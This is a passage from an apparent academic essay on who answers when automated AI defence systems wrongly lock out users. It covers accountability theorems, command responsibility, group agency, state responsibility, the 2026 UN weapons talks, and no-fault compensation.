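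Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI gap is reducible to these older problems. On this view, if an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, the case is one of collective agency, in which people and machines answer together. If it is not, the case is an instance of the problem of many hands. AI still adds new things to be responsible for, such as training data and the criteria used in training, and many more systems. The reduction fits the hospital's case well, but it fits less well when one hobbyist builds, trains and runs a learning robot, because only one person is involved and Matthias's question about prediction remains. For shields, though, if the argument is right, studies of how bureaucracies fail should apply better than talk of unprecedented machines implies.

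### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some combinations of people and machines leave responsibility that nobody can fairly bear. They model a "human-agent collective", a set of people and AI agents who influence one another, and imagine dividing responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. A legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

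1. *Attributability*: anyone with a share made a causal difference to the outcome.
2. *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and doing what they did.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where influence runs in a loop between people and machines. Suppose an analyst reviews the shield's suspensions, the scorer adjusts to her verdicts, and she adjusts to its scores. The symbol |C_min| stands for the number of members in the smallest loop that contains at least one person and one AI agent. Here it is 2, the analyst and the scorer.

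Tibebu and Shemtaga rate each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, both expressed as fractions. They write Λ for the lowest rating among the AI agents in such loops.

The proof begins with an outcome that depends on the loop alone, so that by the first axiom only members of the loop can have shares. To foresee the outcome, each member has to predict at least one machine whose behaviour is partly hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, no share can then exceed 1 − Λ, and the shares together cannot exceed |C_min| × (1 − Λ). But the fourth axiom requires them to add up to 1. A legitimate division is therefore possible only if

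|C_min| × (1 − Λ) ≥ 1, or equivalently Λ ≤ 1 − 1/|C_min|

Above this threshold, which they call the accountability horizon, the axioms contradict one another. Non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.

For a loop of two, the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the scorer's two fractions are 0.8 and 0.75, then Λ is 0.6, and the analyst and the scorer can each bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility. Their shares total at most 0.8, so at least a fifth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. For a loop of five, the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. At the same autonomy of 0.6, five shares of up to 0.4 could total 2, which is more than enough to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.9, each share is at most 0.1, so at least half the responsibility is unassigned.

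So a larger loop allows more autonomy. (Tibebu and Shemtaga say the reverse in one sentence, but their figures agree with the formula.) This is odd, since adding participants is supposed to make responsibility harder to place. The reason is that their model lets machines hold shares of responsibility. In a loop of one analyst and four services with a Λ of 0.6, the analyst can bear at most 0.4, and the services must take the rest. On the standard view, which Porter and colleagues share, AI systems cannot be morally responsible, so this "legitimate" division assigns most of the responsibility to parties that cannot bear it.

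Signals in the hospital's shield ran one way, from the detector to the actuator, with no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that systems without loops remain governable at any level of autonomy. Under their theorem, then, there is no gap in this case, even though cases of this kind are what prompt people to talk about gaps.

### Whether the axioms are fair

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly with a principle from Roman law that every actionable harm has a defendant. But a harm is actionable only if the law already recognises a claim against someone, so the principle can't show that every harm has a culprit. Matthias describes a remotely driven Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and says that in such cases nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

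Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite joint and several liability, under which a court can make each of several wrongdoers pay for the whole of an indivisible harm. This seems to count against them, because if two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each may be fully responsible, and the "shares" then add up to 2. Braham and van Hees use "completeness" for a much weaker demand, that every feature of an outcome has at least one person responsible for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a different weaker version, in which the shares need only reach some fraction γ and the threshold becomes 1 − γ/|C_min|. Requiring half the responsibility instead of all of it raises the threshold for a loop of two from 0.5 to 0.75. The impossibility result still holds, but this version also treats responsibility as something to be divided into shares.

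The foreseeability bound is harder to accept. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. The second axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.0001 and leaves nearly all the rest unassigned, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Courts and ordinary people ask whether the driver should have recognised the danger, and they don't scale responsibility to the odds. Because the axiom also rules out strict liability (the duty to pay for a harm without having been at fault) from the start, the theorem can't count as evidence that strict liability would fail.

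The proof also contains an error. The derivation in the appendix limits a person's foresight to how often the outcome happens anyway, plus a term for what the person can learn about the machine, but the lemma in the main text omits the first part. On the evidence in the hospital's case, about 77 of every 100 such suspensions would be mistakes, so an analyst with audit figures could predict a mistake with a probability of 0.77 without knowing how the scorer works. The lemma would limit her to 0.4. The lemma's limit is therefore false for common errors, and for rare ones the second axiom produces a shortfall whether or not a machine is involved.

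The appendix also argues that people outside the loop do not affect the outcome because they do not change the rules its members follow. But an outsider can affect the outcome by changing the inputs, as the firm that sold the stale feed did.

The experiments on 3,000 synthetic collectives cannot settle any of this. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated random groups of five people and five AI agents, gave the agents random levels of autonomy, and calculated the unassigned share of responsibility. It was zero in every group below the threshold and positive in every group above it. But their formula for that share, 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ), is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold, 1 − 1/|C_min|, so the result only confirms their arithmetic. They say that these experiments test only internal consistency and that nobody has yet estimated the quantities from real deployments. In a separate run on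 smaller groups with highly autonomous agents, only 6.9 percent exceeded the threshold at the lowest setting for the third axiom, but that figure depends on a distribution they chose.

The informal idea behind the lemma remains plausible. People who work in a tight loop with a machine that adapts to them may become unable to predict what they and the machine will do together.

### Whether a gap would matter

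Some philosophers accept that occasionally no one may be to blame and don't think this matters much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. They think the same applies to AI if its makers keep failures as rare as the technology allows and minimise the risk to each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that its meaning for AI is still disputed. This reply was fair in 2021, but it gets weaker as standards for testing AI improve.

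Peter Königs argued in 2022 that believers in the gap have not made clear when it arises or why it should worry anyone. He doubts that it would have bad consequences or breach the ethics of war. Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a gap at all. He thinks responsibility is a flexible practice that includes asking for explanations and correcting what went wrong, and that it can extend to machines. The hospital may well benefit more from getting someone to correct the scorer than from finding a person to blame. But Tigard partly answers a different question, because a patient who suffered during the lockout may also want to know whether anyone wronged them.

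John Danaher went further in a 2022 paper and argued that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People who make such choices can feel guilty for years. Handing the choice to a machine might spare them that guilt, but only if nobody then insists on finding a human to blame. A shield could face such a choice if it could stop an attack on a power grid only by cutting off a clinic.

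The hospital's lockout was not a choice between wrongs, since a milder measure would have worked without wronging anyone. Danaher's argument also assumes that people hand over the choice to escape an unbearable burden, but an operator may do it to escape an ordinary one. The committee that set the threshold had already weighed one group's losses against another's, and there is little reason to excuse it from defending that judgement.

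### Evidence that could change minds

The most useful evidence would come from full investigations of wrongful neutralizations, based on complete records. If they kept finding that everyone had taken reasonable precautions, the case for the gap would be strong. If they usually found an easy check that nobody had been assigned, as in the hospital's case, the gap would look more like poor management. Developers could also record before deployment which kinds of error they expect and how often. Accurate forecasts would undermine Matthias's claim about prediction, at least where it concerns kinds of error, and frequent surprises would support it.

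Those who think responsibility gaps are harmless should change their minds if operators that escape blame take less care, or if their victims go uncompensated more often than the victims of comparable human errors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that both will happen but offer no measurements.

Sparrow's case depends on a machine pursuing a harmful end that nobody gave it, which may also become measurable. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two measures for use after an accident. Agency is how much the system's choices could have changed the chance of the outcome, and the intention quotient is how far its actual choices pushed that chance towards its maximum. High values on both would suggest that the system was steering towards the harm. Investigators would then have to ask whether anyone had chosen that goal or could have noticed it in testing.

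## The view that whoever fields the shield answers for all of it

The cyber agency's staff could not have foreseen that the shield would suspend this hospital on this night, but when they switched it on they knew that a shield which suspends accounts automatically will sometimes suspend the wrong one. Many people think that choosing to field a system whose individual acts nobody can foresee is enough to make whoever chose it answerable for what it does. In one version of this view, a named commander or official answers. In another, the organisation answers as a single body, or the states do if several of them run the shield.

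### A named person answers

When a warship runs aground, its captain usually loses command, even if the captain was asleep and a junior officer misread the chart. Captains know this when they accept the job. The custom gives them a strong reason to train the people on watch, and it means everyone else knows whom to question.

An agency could adopt a similar custom, with the same official signing before the shield went live and appearing before parliament after a mistake. Sparrow's objection is that this would sometimes mean blaming people for what they did not control. That is a reason not to punish the official, but a much weaker reason not to make them explain what happened.

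How much the official is to blame for signing depends on what they knew. Suppose the shield suspends 2,000 accounts a year, and the scorer's figures imply that one suspension in ten will be a mistake. The official has then accepted about 200 wrongful lockouts a year, without knowing who the victims will be. If every suspension relies on the shared feed, the true number is closer to 1,540. Nobody accepted the other 1,340, so the official is to blame for them only if a careful person in that post would have asked how the scorer combined its evidence.

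Diplomats have tried to write a similar idea into the law of war. A UN Group of Governmental Experts has spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft it took into its 2026 meetings, would prohibit the use of such weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The draft also asks states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning.

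Under a rule like this, a commander who pleads that nobody could have known what the weapon would do comes close to admitting a breach. The rule still allows some uncertainty. For example, a naval commander may know that a system will fire only at fast objects diving towards the ship without knowing which objects will come. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants to keep the prohibition. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the prohibition essential, along with requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

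### Command responsibility

Criminal courts need more than a signature. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces;
- the forces committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
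- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to do so;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation.

The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as the director of a cyber agency, who are liable only if they knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to it.

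In 2001 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders "had reason to know" of crimes only if they had information that would have put them on notice. On that approach, an audit report on the shield that sat unread in the commander's office could meet the knowledge requirement, but a failure to order an audit could not. The Rome Statute's phrase "should have known" appears to require commanders to make more effort to find out.

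A wrongful neutralization that no one intended is a more basic problem for the doctrine, because a commander is liable under it only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A classifier can't commit a crime, and the people who run it usually haven't committed one either. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes, and a crew whose system mistakes a clinic for a command post did not mean to hit a clinic. The doctrine therefore works well against a commander who learns that soldiers are using the shield to attack clinics and does nothing, but badly against one whose shield hits a clinic by mistake.

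Some lawyers have suggested treating the machine as a subordinate. This would explain why the commander has a duty to supervise it, but the prosecutor would still need a substitute for the crime a human subordinate would have committed. It seems more natural to charge the commander directly, for launching an attack with a weapon they knew could not tell soldiers from civilians. That would cover the worst cases and exclude most honest mistakes, which may be what criminal law ought to do.

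An agency might also choose the named person for convenience. An official who can't delay the launch, demand the suppliers' data sources or shut the system down is a scapegoat. Making a named person answer for the whole system is fair only if the post comes with those powers, and whether such officials really control their systems is partly a question of fact.

### The organisation answers as one body

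In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had left, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Managers had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. A public inquiry blamed carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990. English law then required proof that someone senior enough to embody the company was individually guilty, and prosecutors could not prove that of anyone.

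Under an act Parliament passed in 2007, an organisation can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if it causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of that breach. Prosecutors no longer have to find one manager who was personally guilty. But the act exempts various military operations and public policy decisions, so the operator of a state shield might not be liable under it.

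In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a theory of why organisations can answer in this way. They define an agent as something that represents how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and can act on the two together. A group is an agent if it is organised so that its members can do this as a unit, with reasonably consistent judgements over time. A company with a board, staff and a way of settling disputes usually qualifies, unlike a crowd on a station platform.

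They also argue that a group's judgements can come apart from those of its members. Suppose three committee members are deciding whether the shield may act alone at night. They agree that it may if mistakes are rare *and* locked-out customers can regain access within an hour, and otherwise not. They vote as follows:

| Member | Are mistakes rare? | Can customers regain access within an hour? | May the shield act alone? |
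|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects what follows from them, even though each member is consistent. To act as one agent, the committee has to give up one of its majority verdicts. If it keeps the first two, the shield will act alone although two of the three members think it shouldn't. With a third condition, a group can even decide against the view of every member, as Pettit's panel of officers did.

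Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always turn individual judgements on connected questions like these into complete and consistent group judgements if it must accept any consistent set of individual views and treat all members equally and all questions alike. A group can avoid the problem by relaxing one of these conditions, for instance by voting on the reasons and deriving the conclusion from them. Ben and Chloe can then truthfully tell the hospital that they opposed letting the shield act alone, but the committee still has to defend the decision, and only the committee's reasons explain it.

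List and Pettit add three conditions for a group to be fit to be held responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and have the control needed to choose. The cyber agency probably meets all three. It chose to field the shield, could have found out about the shared feed, and could have given someone the job of checking. Even if every employee had a good excuse, the agency might not, because only the agency had the power to create that job.

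List and Pettit think employees can still be held responsible for their own parts in what the organisation did. But they worry that if only individuals could be held responsible, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that harm was nobody's fault.

Those who believe, as Porter and colleagues do, that an institution's agency is only the agency of its members can reply that the committee is just Ana, Ben, Chloe and a rule. List and Pettit agree that the committee consists of nothing else. But they claim that one can't work out its view on a question from the members' views on that question alone, so it is useful, and not just a figure of speech, to treat the committee as having a view. This seems right for explaining what a committee does. It is harder to say whether it is enough for guilt, partly because the people who bear an organisation's punishment, such as taxpayers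 or customers, may have had no vote.

### Whether the services form a group agent

List extended the theory to machines in a 2021 paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that corporations and advanced AI systems raise similar problems because both are nonhuman agents that pursue goals and affect people. He tentatively accepted that an AI system might one day qualify as a responsible agent, as a company can. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if some arrangement transferred liability to another party.

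In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to many AI systems at once. They think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills. In their example, no single agent can produce a financial report, but one can coordinate others that search for news, extract figures from company filings and analyse trends. They suggest that such agents could form group agents, as people form corporations, and that a group's beliefs and aims might differ from those of its members.

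They also describe a looser arrangement, in which agents interact within a system such as a market, and they cite Drexler's services as an example. The difference matters for responsibility because a market can produce a price that no trader chose, yet nobody thinks the market decided on it or should answer for it. Tomašev and colleagues note that the problem of many hands makes accountability hard to track in large systems of agents, and that central oversight may not be possible.

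The hospital's shield looks more like a market, or perhaps a production line. One could say that it represented the hospital as a threat, with a score of 0.90, and aimed to suspend threats, but only in the thin sense that a thermostat has a representation and an aim. List and Pettit's group agents must also be able to keep their judgements in order. Nothing in the shield could detect that two flags rested on one stale entry, or weigh a night without medical records against the theft of some scans.

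The tests for spotting a patchwork intelligence would not help much here. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no single agent in them can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These are signs of ability, and a very able network could still have no settled view for which it could answer. A shield with a general-purpose coordinator that tracked the evidence, heard objections and revised its plans would be a better candidate for something that can answer than the five services.

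The agency and its four suppliers do not form a group agent either. Contracts connect them, but they have no common procedure for reaching a judgement. They could create one by setting up a joint board with power to hear complaints and order changes to any service. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people, such as strangers on a train, can be responsible for failing to organise itself when the need to act is plain. If she is right, her argument applies even more clearly to firms that have lawyers and sell parts of the same system.

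### The shield as a legal person

A legislature could make the shield itself a legal person, able to hold money and appear in court, even if it did not believe that the shield thinks or feels. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign to solve practical problems. Under this approach, lawmakers could assign those rights and duties separately, so that an AI system could be sanctioned without having a vote.

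Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest it. If the owners don't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to satisfy the claim. Courts adopted this approach because ships can do great damage while their owners hide abroad or behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent caused harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

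This is a sensible answer to a problem that most shields don't have. The agency that fielded the hospital's shield, for example, can be found and has a budget. A shield is also worse security for a claim than a ship. It may own nothing except software that is of little use to a buyer, and a court that seized it would leave everyone else it protects undefended. A legislature would have to give the shield a fund or an insurance policy to pay claims, and it could attach the same fund or policy to the agency without making the shield a legal person.

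Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that companies could also use artificial persons to avoid liability. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. AI experts and lawyers strongly criticised the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Personhood may still be worth keeping for a shield whose operator has dissolved or can't be found, provided that any surviving operator remains liable too.

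### A shield run by several states

International law has long held states responsible for the acts of their parts. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts accept many of them as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. No one needs to have intended the breach, unless the particular obligation requires intent.

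The conduct of a state's own organs, such as its army or cyber agency, is attributable to it. So is the conduct of private firms that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of people who act on the state's instructions or under its control. Officials' conduct counts even when they exceed their authority, so a government could not avoid attribution by saying that its committee had approved action only against accounts with a true probability above 0.85. Since the government uses the shield as a tool, most lawyers would probably treat what the shield does as the government's own conduct.

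Suppose three states run a shield together and it wrongly disables a server in a fourth. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, though it can't recover more than its total loss. The International Court of Justice ruled on a similar case in 1992. Australia, New Zealand and Britain had jointly administered Nauru, where miners stripped much of the island for phosphate. The court let Nauru bring its claim against Australia alone, without deciding how much of the loss Australia should bear, and the two countries settled the next year.

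Dividing the shield among the three states could weaken this protection. If one supplies the detector, another the scorer and the third the actuator, each may argue that it committed, at most, a separate and smaller wrong. A state that only assisted another is normally responsible only if it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful, and the state that supplied the scorer may not have known the server existed. The states could prevent this by agreeing in advance that anything the shield does is the act of all three.

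States might prefer to put the shield under an international organisation, but victims could then find that the court they turn to has no jurisdiction over it. In March 2000 some boys in Kosovo found unexploded bomblets from NATO's air campaign. One boy died and his brother lost his sight. Their father complained to the European Court of Human Rights about France, whose troops led the international force in that area. In its 2007 decision in *Behrami*, the court attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN, whose mission supervised demining. In a joined case, it held that the force's conduct also counted as the UN's, because the Security Council had kept ultimate authority and control. The court rejected the complaints because it has no jurisdiction over the UN.

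Dutch courts looked more closely at who could have prevented the harm. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, an enclave under UN protection, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. A Dutch battalion under UN command had made three of these men leave its compound. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for their deaths. It reasoned that the same conduct can be attributed to both the UN and a state, and that the Dutch government had effective control because it had helped direct the evacuation after the enclave fell.

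In 2019 the Supreme Court also held the state liable to the relatives of about 350 other men, for failing to give the men the choice of staying in the compound. It put the men's chance of surviving there at 10 percent, so it limited liability to 10 percent of the relatives' losses. The figure reflects that lost chance of survival, not a finding that the Netherlands bore a tenth of the blame for the massacre.

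The Dutch approach is much better for victims, and the European court has moved some way from *Behrami*. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), it held Britain responsible for detaining a man in Iraq because the Security Council had neither ultimate authority nor effective control over the troops. But effective control is an awkward test for a shield. Officers at Srebrenica decided who left the compound, whereas perhaps no government controls a particular act that a shield takes in under a second. A court would then have to ask who could have paused the system or changed the service at fault.

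### The UN talks of 2026

Governments discussed accountability for autonomous weapons for much of 2026 and were close to agreeing that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", in the words of the GGE on LAWS draft. The draft would require states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and to have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful.

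The draft would also have made it hard to avoid these duties by splitting a weapon into services. It described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A missile shield assembled from separate detectors and classifiers could fit that description. The shield that locked out the hospital would not, because the convention covers only weapons in armed conflict.

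The disagreements were about what people must do to be answerable. At the March session, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Varella (2026), writing for a peace organisation in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". A duty of good faith would be easier to meet than a duty of control, because a commander could honestly take care and still have little influence over what the weapon did.

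The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mozambique's delegate said that greater autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility. Ukraine wanted to keep the duty to investigate and denied that it was purely a state's internal affair. Britain said that calling a system "traceable" generally means that people can reconstruct the data and logic behind its output, not that they can trace the weapon to an accountable decision-maker. An agency running a shield could therefore have a fully traceable scorer for which nobody is accountable.

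In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it selects the objects within that category, the system counts as autonomous. A swarm that an officer sends after one tank formation therefore differs from a swarm told to attack tanks.

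The group adopted its report by consensus only after delegations had removed some of its contents. In another United Nations transcript, Chile regretted the loss of a paragraph against making weapons that armies cannot use lawfully. Without it, the text puts less weight on those who make and buy the weapons. Turkey said before the adoption that "must" in the text only restated existing obligations, and that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down".

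A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference, the chair confirmed that the report included measures on responsibility and accountability. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

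The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that this effort fell short. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single objection could block the proposal.

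The 128 parties agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Until states adopt something stronger, a government whose autonomous weapon hits the wrong target will answer under the general rules on state responsibility and the existing law of war. Those rules leave the government to decide which official, if any, has to explain the mistake in public.

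## The view that victims should be paid without finding fault

Suppose the lockout kept the hospital from opening its records for two days, and it lost €1 million by sending patients elsewhere. Suppose too that one patient had a severe reaction to a drug because her doctors couldn't see that she was allergic to it. Proving that someone was careless could take years, and perhaps nobody was. Many lawyers and economists think the hospital and the patient should be compensated without having to prove that anyone was at fault.

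Courts have sometimes made people pay for harm they were right to cause. During a storm at Duluth, Minnesota, in 1905, the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock, and the wind and waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In 1910 the state's supreme court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the ship's owner pay because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, an AI defence harms some users to protect others when its method of protecting millions of accounts also locks out a few harmless ones.

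### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, defends a broader principle for harms caused by combinations of individually harmless actions. If Alice and Bob intend different things and their actions together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that they intended the disaster. Under a moral theory based only on intentions, nobody is then responsible. Floridi would start from the harm, find the network of people and programs that caused it, and treat every member as fully responsible by default. Members could then try to show that they deserve a smaller share or none. Floridi models this on neural network training, which passes an error back through the layers and adjusts the connections until the output improves.

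Floridi illustrates the idea with two Dutch cases. Traffic rules in the Netherlands let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three cyclists who had ridden this way fully responsible, because each could easily have put things right. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had joined three others on a river where only three could moor side by side. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

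The default covers too many parties in the hospital case. The hospital helped cause its own lockout by moving its archive that night, so it would start out fully responsible even though it was the victim. It would be excused under the reasoning in the boats case, because it could not have known about the stale entry. Suppliers A and B are more like the cyclists, since either could have disclosed its feed. This result seems right, but reaching it requires asking who could have prevented the harm, which is close to the search for fault that the default was supposed to replace.

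Floridi admits that his rule will sometimes be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm. He replies that everyone would know the rule in advance and would watch one another more carefully. He also keeps this kind of responsibility separate from legal liability, and its purpose is to prevent future harm, not to compensate anyone for past harm. Compensation is easier to defend than blame in such cases, because a company can pay for a mistake without being judged morally at fault.

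The economic argument doesn't rely on moral responsibility. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that either rule can lead firms to take proper care, but only strict liability also makes them consider how much of a risky activity to do. Suppose a bank extends its shield to small accounts, where it prevents €1 million of theft a year but causes €1.5 million in losses from wrongful lockouts. Under a negligence rule, a careful bank would pay nothing for the lockouts and carry on, but under strict liability it would have to pay for them and so would not cover those accounts.

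This works because the bank keeps the money the shield saves. A public agency that paid for every wrongful lockout but gained nothing from the thefts it stopped might raise its threshold so high that the shield missed real attacks.

### Errors that are certain in total

A shield that examines ten million events a day and wrongly acts on one in a million will carry out ten wrongful neutralizations a day, or 3,650 a year. Like the official who signed for 200 lockouts a year, its operator can predict roughly how many victims there will be, but not who they will be. If the errors are independent, their daily number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. There will be between 4 and 16 errors on about 96 days in 100, and a day with none about once every sixty years.

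If the 3,650 victims each year lose an average of €2,000, the total is €7.3 million, which the operator can budget for. Spread over 20 million protected accounts, that is about 37 cents per account. Without compensation, the victims bear all of these losses, although the system protects everyone else as well. This is probably the best argument for paying victims without finding fault.

The figures are less reassuring if the errors are not independent. A single stale entry in a shared feed might lock out 3,000 accounts in one night, even if the long-run average stayed at ten lockouts a day.

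### Who would pay the hospital

If the law made the operator strictly liable, the agency would pay the hospital €1 million and compensate the patient once each had shown that the shield caused their losses. The agency could try to recover the money from supplier C, but that would depend on its contract with C and would not delay payment to the hospital.

A legislature could instead make the agency and its suppliers jointly and severally liable. The hospital might claim the whole sum from supplier B because B has the most money. B would then have to pursue the others for their shares, and if one had gone bankrupt, the rest would cover its share. This rule suits a system with many parts, because the hospital doesn't have to work out who contributed what. But it is hard on a wealthy firm that supplied a minor component, and some firms might stop selling to shields.

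Liability by market share is for victims who can't tell which firm harmed them. It comes from a 1980 California case about DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later and could not find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills their mothers took. The state's supreme court let them claim from manufacturers in proportion to market share. The hospital knows its suppliers, so it would need this rule only if, say, three firms' feeds had gone into one list and nobody had recorded which firm supplied the stale entry. Firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market would then pay €500,000, €300,000 and €200,000. But all DES pills had the same formula, whereas some feeds are much better maintained than others, so a careful firm would pay for a careless one's mistakes.

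Governments could also require operators to carry insurance, as most require drivers to do. The insurer would pay the hospital and charge more to operators with bad records. It could also refuse to cover a shield until someone had checked it for shared inputs, which was nobody's job at the agency. Insurers prefer to cover independent errors because they can predict the total. They are warier of errors that happen together, such as 3,000 lockouts in a night, and might cap their cover at the point where victims needed it most.

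The last tool is a compensation fund. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988. It pays people harmed by certain vaccines without requiring proof of fault, and is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. A fund for shields could raise the 37 cents per account through a similar levy and pay the hospital even if the agency and all its suppliers had disappeared. But the levy would give nobody much reason to improve unless it varied with each operator's record.

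### What European law offers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product for which the maker is liable without fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. Many governments are late. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted its law by June. Januschewsky's blog post for small businesses, *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), noted on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private firm.

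The patient can claim under the directive because she suffered a personal injury, but the hospital can't, because only natural persons can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money that the agent loses. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if nobody used the data for professional purposes.

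The patient would have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the suppliers to disclose relevant evidence. If they refuse, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The suppliers can try to rebut either presumption.

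Her strongest claim is probably against supplier C. In judging whether the scorer was defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, and two classifiers with a common source are an obvious example. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time would fail, because checking for independence is elementary statistics. C's better defence is that it made only a component and that the fault lay in the agency's design of the whole system.

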